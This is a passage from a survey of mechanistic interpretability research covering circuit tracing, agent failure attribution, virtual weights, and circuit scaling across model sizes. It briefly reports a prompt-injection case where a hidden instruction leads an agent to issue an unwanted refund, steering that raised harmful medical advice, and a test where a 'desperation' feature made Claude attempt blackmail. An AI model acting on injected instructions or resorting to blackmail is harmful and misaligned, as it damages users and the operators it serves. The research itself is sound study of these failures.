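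Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that tracing from one well-chosen position can find features that affect a whole answer. They studied a prompt that got Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice in 28% of responses, and traced attribution only from the last token before the answer. Silencing a group of features that responded to the word "pills" raised this rate to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent. Doubling the strength of a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. They did not trace how the features' influence passed from one generated word to the next.

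### Long agent runs

The problem is harder for agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 runs, which averaged 33 steps on command-line tasks and 28 on software repairs, though some were as long as 200. Generating 100 continuations from every step of a 200-step run would take about two million more steps. Each continuation would also need the files, web pages and accounts as they were at that step of the original run, and some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot safely be repeated.

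*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) nevertheless uses interventions, because reading the record alone can mislead. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but its cause is the decision one step earlier. To find such causes, the method changes a step and checks whether the outcome changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also favours resampling a step over deleting it, since deletion puts the agent in an unnatural situation. It points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changed the agent's decision at a later step.

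Other methods work from the record of the run instead of repeating it. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from signs of negative feedback in the record and uses a language model and fixed rules to work back to a cause. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the earliest decisive mistake, which came a median of 48 steps before the end. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the paper's own method did so in 24.1%. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) likewise reports that causes often lie far from the behaviour they produce and act through several intermediate steps, so scoring each step separately can miss them.

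These methods do not examine the model's internals. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reads the agent's internal representations at every step and relates them to how well the run is going, which it estimates by sampling possible continuations. The aim is to find the step at which the representations of a failing run begin to diverge from those of a successful one. Researchers would then know where to look for a circuit, but not what the circuit does.

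## Why readable parts may not explain the whole

Anyone with a copy of an open model can record every weight and every activation on any prompt, as often as they like. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this access to a brain. Even so, researchers can explain only a little of what such a model does, and some doubt that better labels for its parts will change this. Their argument has four premises:

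1. Every part of the model is visible.
2. The model's behaviour depends on how the parts interact.
3. The interactions are too numerous for anyone to hold in mind.
4. Understanding a behaviour means grasping the interactions that produce it.

If all four premises are true, seeing every part of the model is not enough to understand it. Induction heads illustrate the second premise, and the third is hard to deny because the number of links and paths grows with depth.

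The argument leaves open the possibility that people could understand a model without holding all of it in mind. Programmers already work this way on operating systems. They read one function at a time and rely on short summaries of the rest, such as "this function sorts the list". This works because the summaries are accurate and someone can check them.

The number of interactions may therefore be only a practical problem, which more time, better software and automated helpers would reduce. A fundamental limit would remain however much help researchers had. For example, a model might have no accurate summary short enough for a person to use, the evidence might fit several explanations equally well, or finding the right explanation might take more computation than any computer could perform. Researchers would need separate evidence for each of these limits.

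### A microprocessor with every wire known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies a system whose parts are all visible and whose workings engineers already understand. The system is the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip's circuitry under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could reproduce the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

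Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing any one of the other 385 affected some of the games but not all. These 385 perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and another did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

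Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples they show was directly involved in setting that brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but finding these real variables did not show them how the chip processes information.

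This failure strongly supports the claim that seeing all of a system's parts is not enough to understand it, because missing data cannot explain the failure. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot understand a system with thousands of interacting parts, because engineering students understand this one. They learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. At each level, students can ignore most of the details of the level below.

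Jonas and Kording's methods did not recover that hierarchy, partly because of the experiments they could run. They point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. Interpretability researchers can usually choose their inputs that precisely, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Dallas with Oakland. But unlike the 6502, which people designed in modules, a language model has an internal organisation that nobody designed. If training produces no comparable hierarchy, the model may have no part equivalent to the chip's adder.

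### Connections between features that never meet

A wiring diagram of a language model would have a problem that the chip's does not, because many of its connections would do nothing useful. Suppose feature $a$ writes the vector $d_a$ to the residual stream and feature $b$ reads the stream along the vector $e_b$. Ignoring attention and normalisation, the direct connection between them has the strength

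$$w_{ab} = e_b^\top d_a .$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight because it is calculated from the vectors rather than stored in the model. It does not depend on the prompt, so a table of all virtual weights might seem to be the complete circuit diagram.

However, because features overlap in the stream, most pairs have some accidental connection. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Among 30 million random unit vectors, the one closest to a given direction has a dot product of about 0.09 with it. A feature's strongest connection could therefore be accidental. Accidental connections, which are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse, are called interference weights.

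Ameisen and colleagues found that the connections between their transcoders' features, called virtual weights, were mostly hard to understand without reference to a prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens, so even a large weight might never carry a signal.

Ignoring pairs of features that never occur together, an obvious remedy, would also delete some of the most important connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together because the connection works. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find features that were active for one name and not the other.

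*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, examines this problem in a model small enough to measure in full. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million of these weights, more than 100 for each original parameter.

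One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely" and the MLP path favours "ATION", so reading any one of these paths alone would give the wrong prediction. The model predicts "E" because it is the one continuation that every path scores fairly highly.

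The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse, but it does little harm in practice because other paths outweigh it. To separate such weights from useful ones, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the output probabilities) and, where feasible, its helpfulness (how much the prediction error rises without it). The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

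The largest weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. A feature for line breaks was more confusing, because its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text and the input from the line-break token itself was weak. However, position affects this feature by two routes, and the researchers found that the two contributions roughly cancel, leaving a nearly constant amount, so the two sets of weights can only be understood together.

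Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a unit of information), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats, so most of the diagram is dispensable. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the model, and the model has only one layer. Choosing which weights to keep also required running the model on about 537 million tokens of text. A diagram drawn from the weights alone has to be combined with data on the text the model encounters, so it cannot by itself show what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

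Knowing what a feature connects to can also make its label more accurate. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active on the word "green" and promote words for green. When they asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red" and suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

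They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of features, made the test deliberately hard by choosing features that looked alike, and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, when it saw only the usual description of each feature, the texts that activated it. Adding the tokens the feature promotes and its connections to later features helped only somewhat, improving the score to 0.355.

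### Several explanations that fit one network

Even if researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly, the same network might contain another that does so too. For example, suppose a network with four hidden neurons takes two true-or-false inputs, $a$ and $b$, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is true. Its neurons compute "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ and $b$", "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". The network adds the first, third and fourth values, subtracts the second, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.

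| $a$ | $b$ | or | and | $a$ without $b$ | $b$ without $a$ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher keeps only the "or" and "and" neurons, the network still gives every answer correctly, and the researcher would conclude that it checks for either input and then rules out both. Another researcher who keeps only the other two neurons also gets every correct answer, but would conclude that the network looks for each input occurring alone. The two circuits share no neurons, and each fails if either of its neurons is removed. Even a single neuron can be read in different ways, since the "and" neuron could equally be a "not both" neuron that signals by switching off.

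Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the available evidence cannot single it out. Méloux and coworkers found this problem in a small trained network, where many circuits fit the behaviour and many interpretations fit the same circuit. Equally careful researchers who first look for a circuit and then ask what it computes can therefore reach different answers.

More demanding tests can remove some of the ambiguity. In the example above, when both inputs are true, switching off the "and" neuron changes the output from 0 to 1. The second circuit cannot explain this because it does not contain that neuron. Forcing the "$a$ without $b$" neuron on also changes the output from 0 to 1, which the first circuit cannot explain for the same reason. An account that predicts the effect of every such intervention has to include all four neurons, which makes it longer than either circuit.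 The ambiguity therefore came partly from preferring a small circuit and partly from testing only the output. Nobody can try every intervention in a large model, so some ambiguity is likely to remain.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, connect this problem to false discoveries. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the standard analysis tested many regions without allowing for chance. The same could easily happen with features. If a test wrongly flags one irrelevant feature in 10,000, it will flag about 1,000 in a dictionary of 10 million.

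Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal experiments can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For a claimed circuit, one alternative might be that the same method finds an equally good circuit in an untrained copy of the model. Such tests would weed out many bad explanations, but they would not help researchers choose between the two circuits in the four-neuron network, because both are really there.

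### How hard it is to search for a circuit

The attention heads of GPT-2 Small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets, so nobody can find the smallest working circuit by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this problem have no algorithm that is efficient in every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

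Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that consist only of layers of neurons, like the MLP layers of a transformer. The hard problems include finding a smallest set of neurons that

- reproduces the network's output on its own (a sufficient circuit),
- changes the output when someone removes it (ablation) or fixes its activations at chosen values (clamping),
- gives the output of a different run when it receives that run's activations (patching), or
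- has a neuron in common with every sufficient circuit (a necessary circuit).

These are close to what interpretability researchers look for in practice. Many of the problems stay hard even when an approximate or probably correct answer is enough. Restricting them to networks with few layers does not make them easy either, so this difficulty is separate from the growth in the number of paths with depth. The difficulty also depends on whether the circuit has to work on one input or on all of them, since even checking a proposed circuit is hard when it has to cover every input.

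Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier questions that algorithms can answer quickly. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. Removing the network's neurons one at a time, in any order, eventually breaks it, so some single removal must take it from working to failing. A binary search can find such a removal by first testing the network with the first half of the neurons removed. If the network still works, a breaking point lies in the second half of the order, and if not, one lies in the first half. Each test halves the range, so a million neurons take about 20 tests. The search is fast because it doesn't check every neuron, so the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary ones.

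It is also easy to find neurons that are active on every input in one set and on none in another, because each neuron can be checked in turn. It is feasible to check whether an output stays the same no matter which neurons in a small set are removed, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets. The computation required doubles with each neuron added to the set but grows slowly with the size of the network.

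The hardness results apply to the worst case. To prove them, complexity theorists typically show how to build a network in which finding the circuit would solve a difficult logic puzzle. Trained networks may look nothing like these constructed ones. In chip design, standard programs often solve logic problems with millions of variables, even though the general problem is as hard as any of those above. If a few heads matter far more than the rest, as they do in the "Mary and John" circuit, a simple search that starts with the strongest heads will find most of what matters.

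Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are generally so convenient. The backup heads in the same circuit partly support their doubt, because redundant parts make the smallest circuit hard to find. Researchers rarely need the smallest circuit, though. The theorems rule out a general method guaranteed to find it, but they don't show how well approximate methods work on the models people use.

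### Readable neurons and whole behaviours

In late 2026, a dispute over whether neurons are readable made part of the visibility argument testable. If neurons are readable after all, researchers can check whether whole behaviours become clear as a result.

The case for readable neurons comes largely from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata considers each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a reader ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying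 on a single score.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things are the result of what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more and more related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

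In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed this with a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, divides its neurons into experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description alone repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

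Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached related conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

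All three publications partly address how neurons work together. Cammarata regards neurons as the network's own building blocks and proposes having AI agents run large-scale experiments on how they connect. He says he mostly understands one whole network, an improved version of the image classifier InceptionV1, which is far simpler than a language model. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by the circuits it takes part in, tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Shone and Dunlap come closest to explaining a whole behaviour in a language model, the recall of a fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the recall was spread out but still readable.

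Recalling a fact is one of the simpler things a language model does. Researchers at Transluce, a lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, report that neuron descriptions and neuron circuits were not enough when they tried to explain more complex behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the same lab, had already reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders, and had built a circuit-tracing method on them. The lab therefore had readable neurons and working circuits, and no obvious reason to play them down, but its researchers still found something missing. Their experience is limited to particular methods and does not prove that better ones would fail.

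Readable parts might not be enough, partly because larger models use more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues' test. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models showed the same pattern, with the number increasing between 1.4-fold and sixfold.

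The number of interactions may grow faster than the number of neurons. A set of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, and a set of 286,000 has about 41 billion, roughly 400 times as many. Most pairs probably do not interact meaningfully. The count also covers everything the model needs to predict a token well, including grammar and spelling, and a circuit for one behaviour may need only a small part of it. But even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, a list of the active ones would be about as long as a novel and would not include the connections between them.

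Another objection is that an explanation should be judged on inputs that nobody has tried, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues in a reply to Goodfire. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on nonsense, on attempts to get round the model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The reply also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description that predicts a neuron's activity with 95% accuracy may still not meet that standard. If a prompt mentions the Titanic, for example, readers can guess without any labels that a Titanic neuron will be active and that the answer will concern a ship.

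The neuron results weaken the claim that the parts are unreadable, but they leave the claim about interactions largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to explain a behaviour more complicated than recalling a fact in terms of labelled neurons and their connections, then use that explanation to predict what the model does on new inputs.

### Explaining a complex system at a higher level

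A more radical objection is that researchers have started at the wrong level. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott compare language models to the weather, living organisms and minds. These are complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not trace molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. They look for higher-level patterns, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should too.

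Part of their argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte and about a billion times smaller. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, they suggest, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave things out, probably including the rare cases that need special treatment, and these may matter most in safety work. They cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

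This argument is strongest against an explanation that is both short and complete. It leaves open the possibility of useful explanations that are shorter than the model. A telephone directory is long, but one sentence can explain how it works because nearly all of its length is entries in the same format. Much of a language model may be similar. The steps Claude uses to link Dallas to Austin could be the same for every city, with only the entries differing, so a researcher would need to understand those steps only once. How far this helps depends on how much of the model consists of such regular entries and how much consists of exceptions that interact, which nobody has measured.

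The comparison with the weather also supports both sides. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but they work with temperature and pressure, which physicists can derive from the motion of molecules. Knowledge of the parts can therefore lead to higher-level explanations, as it does for the 6502, whose transistors can be grouped into gates and the gates into adders. But physicists discovered the gas laws before they could explain them with molecules, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to start with the higher-level description. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

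Arithmetic is the clearest example in language models of a higher level built from known parts. Haiku's pathways for the last digit and the rough size of a sum consist of many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, feed features for sums ending in 5, and that groups like these combine into more precise ones. Once researchers have checked the connections, they can summarise dozens of features as "works out the last digit" and ignore the details, as a student does with the one-bit adders.

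Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check because researchers can test them on every pair of numbers in a range. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For example, they mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, which is the result it leads to. Higher-level units are harder to identify in ordinary language. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. They found only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts, and in larger transcoders these features were narrower still. "Say 'during'" may be a real regularity in the model's behaviour, but a person has to decide which features belong to it and combine them.

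Many purposes don't require the full hierarchy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to answer practical questions about models without explaining any model completely. An auditor used the neurons to help find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as methods that need training, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Without having to explain what else the models could do, they found that most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

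Goel, Kauvar and Turner give a similar example. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, and the researchers wanted to know which of them could lead the model to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Only one connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. A developer could now monitor that feature, but the experiment cannot rule out that something else would produce the same behaviour in a different scenario. A developer who needs to rule that out faces the problem of rare cases again.

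## Whether circuits are harder to find in larger and deeper models

Many researchers expect circuits to be harder to find in larger models because a computation can be spread over more components. They can test this by comparing circuits for the same behaviour in models of different sizes, but the result depends on how they measure difficulty. A larger model's circuit might contain more components, explain less of the behaviour, or vary more between sets of inputs. Finding it might also take more hours of human work, which researchers rarely record.

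### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a model far larger than any in previous circuit studies. They examined how the model answers multiple-choice exam questions, focusing on how it finds the letter that goes with the right answer rather than how it knows which answer is right.

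Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 5,120 heads. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP layer contributed directly to the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads, so the two head counts are similar even though Chinchilla is about 600 times larger. However, the tasks differ, and the 45 components cover only the last stage of Chinchilla's computation.

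Explaining what the components did was harder. The most important heads attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and copied it. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, which suggested that the queries and keys represented something simple, such as "the second item in a list". If so, the heads should have worked with any labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

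The standard methods found components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the explanation of those components held only for familiar formats. The study cannot show whether the model's size caused this, because it had no smaller model that could do the task. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the larger model did so 68% of the time.

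### The same tasks across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) chose four tasks that small models can do: the "Mary and John" task, choosing a pronoun to match a name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model and task, they used an automatic method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

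They worked out the "Mary and John" circuit by hand in the 160-million-parameter model. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this signal to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. They then tested each step in the larger models and found the same algorithm, with small differences. For example, the larger models also used a type of head, absent from the smaller model's circuit, that detects duplicate tokens.

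Circuits in larger models tended to have more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the date task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With only six models, correlations of 0.6 or 0.72 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that circuits grow with model size is solid only for the date task. Larger models were easier to study in one respect, because the components in their circuits changed less during training.

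*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, using a task in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence. The model reads six random words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They used five groups of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed, and searched each model for a circuit on three separate samples from each group.

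The overlap in the table is the number of connections that two circuits from the same group share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Pythia model | Layers × heads per layer | Connections in the model | Connections in an average circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | about 410 (30.9%) | 0.80 |
| 160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | about 1,410 (12.3%) | 0.59 |
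| 410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | about 3,550 (4.4%) | 0.45 |
| 1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | about 910 (9.1%) | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | about 2,260 (2.8%) | 0.39 |

The 1B model has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M model but fewer layers and heads, and its circuits have about a quarter as many connections. This suggests circuit size depends more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters. The comparison is not exact, because the circuits for the two largest models reproduced the models' outputs less closely. They would probably have needed more connections to match the outputs as closely as the 410M circuits did.

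As models get larger, two searches for the same task find circuits that overlap less, and in the 1.4B model they share only 39% of their connections. But the circuits are interchangeable in use, since a circuit found with one sample of words was about as accurate on another sample from the same group. The ratio between the two accuracies ranged from 0.99 to 1.02 across the five models. In every model above 70M, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five groups were enough for nearly all of a circuit's performance. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads were in the part of the circuit that every group shared.

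The mechanism is therefore much the same at each size, but a larger model has more equivalent routes, and a single search picks some of them more or less arbitrarily. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs find, but this takes more computing time. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide differences between model sizes. In the 1.4B model, the connections common to all five groups gave only about 12% accuracy by themselves. Many studies use a looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Under that test, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model and 22 points in the 70M model. The looser test can therefore make a large model's circuit look nearly complete when it is far from complete.

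Head counts are even less consistent, because they depend on how important a head must be to be included. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million to about a billion parameters. The circuit had 11 of the 384 heads in the 410M Pythia model and 3 of the 128 in the 1B model, so here too the model with more parameters but fewer layers had the smaller circuit.

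### Grouped query attention

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. The study compares Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention.

In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already read. With $h$ query heads per layer and $n$ sets of keys and values, each group contains $r = h/n$ query heads. If the heads are numbered from zero, head $i$ computes

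$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor ,$$

where $Q_i$ contains the head's own queries, $K_g$ and $V_g$ are the keys and values of its group, and $d$ is the width of a head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values in each layer, so seven heads share each set. The seven can attend to different positions, but they all copy from the same values.

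Venkatesh tested three behaviours: the "Mary and John" task, continuing a pattern in random repeated tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each model, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the damage reached 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed. The facts known to all are those that every model in the family answered correctly.

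| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts known to all | Facts known to that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Model size predicts these numbers poorly. Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer removals than the much smaller Pythia 1.4B on every task. Within each family, the count rose with size on the repeated-token task but not on the others.

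However, the difference between the families comes partly from how removals are counted. Removing one set of values in a Qwen model silences every query head in the group, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. One such removal affects more heads than the two to five removed from the Pythia models on the name task. For repeated tokens, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could silence up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Facts are the only task where the gap is usually too large for grouping to explain, and even there Pythia 6.9B needed only four removals on the facts it knew itself.

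Venkatesh describes a phase transition in factual recall as models grow. Removing all attention in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. The most important head was also in the first layer in the two larger models, but in the fifth layer in the smallest. Recall thus seems to start depending on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper reports eight removals for the 0.5B model in the text but one in the table, so it is less clear that the number of components falls.

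A bottleneck also may not be where the model recalls facts. In both larger Qwen models, the same group of first-layer heads ranked highest for facts and for the name task. These tasks have little in common, so the group may do something more general that all later layers rely on, such as preparing the tokens for further processing. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the transistors that every game needed. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer caused no damage on the name task, which shows that location matters, but showing that the group is specific to these tasks would require a test on ordinary text.

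When the set of facts changed, the top heads for facts stayed the same in the Qwen models, but in Pythia 6.9B the top head moved from layer 4 to layer 16. Venkatesh sees the stability in Qwen as an advantage for safety monitoring, because a monitor built on a stable circuit should behave consistently. But the same doubt applies here, because a component that the model needs for everything would also rank first for every set of facts, and monitoring it would reveal little about any one behaviour.

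The comparison also does not separate architecture from training. Qwen and Pythia differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh used a question-and-answer format for facts in Qwen but plain sentences in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. All three Qwen models use grouped query attention, but their most important heads are in different places, so attention type cannot be the only factor.

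### What added layers do

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth, but a deeper model doesn't necessarily use its extra layers for longer chains of computation. Csordás and colleagues ran a variant of their layer-skipping test on Llama 3.1 70B in which they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had barely any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The layers in the second half seem to adjust the prediction for the current token rather than compute results that later tokens use. Someone tracing how information early in a text reaches a much later answer might therefore be able to ignore many of the upper layers at the early positions.

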